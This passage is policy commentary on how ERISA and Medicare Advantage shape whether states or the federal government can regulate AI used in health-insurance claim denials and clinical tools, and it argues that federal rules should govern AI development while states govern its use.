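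ERISA, a federal law in place for half a century, lets a company with workers in 30 states offer them all the same health plan, which benefits the company and probably some workers. But Pennsylvania can't require human review of AI denials in that plan, and ERISA's rules on claims don't specifically address AI. Medicare Advantage is a better argument for national rules, because federal officials both overrode state law and told plans how they may use algorithms.

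The most sensible division is probably for the federal government to regulate how AI is developed and for states to regulate how it is used in care and coverage. A program that detects brain bleeds is the same product in every state, so testing it separately in each one would waste effort. States already license the doctors who use it and most of the insurers that pay for the scans, and they are better placed to investigate when a doctor or insurer relies on it carelessly.
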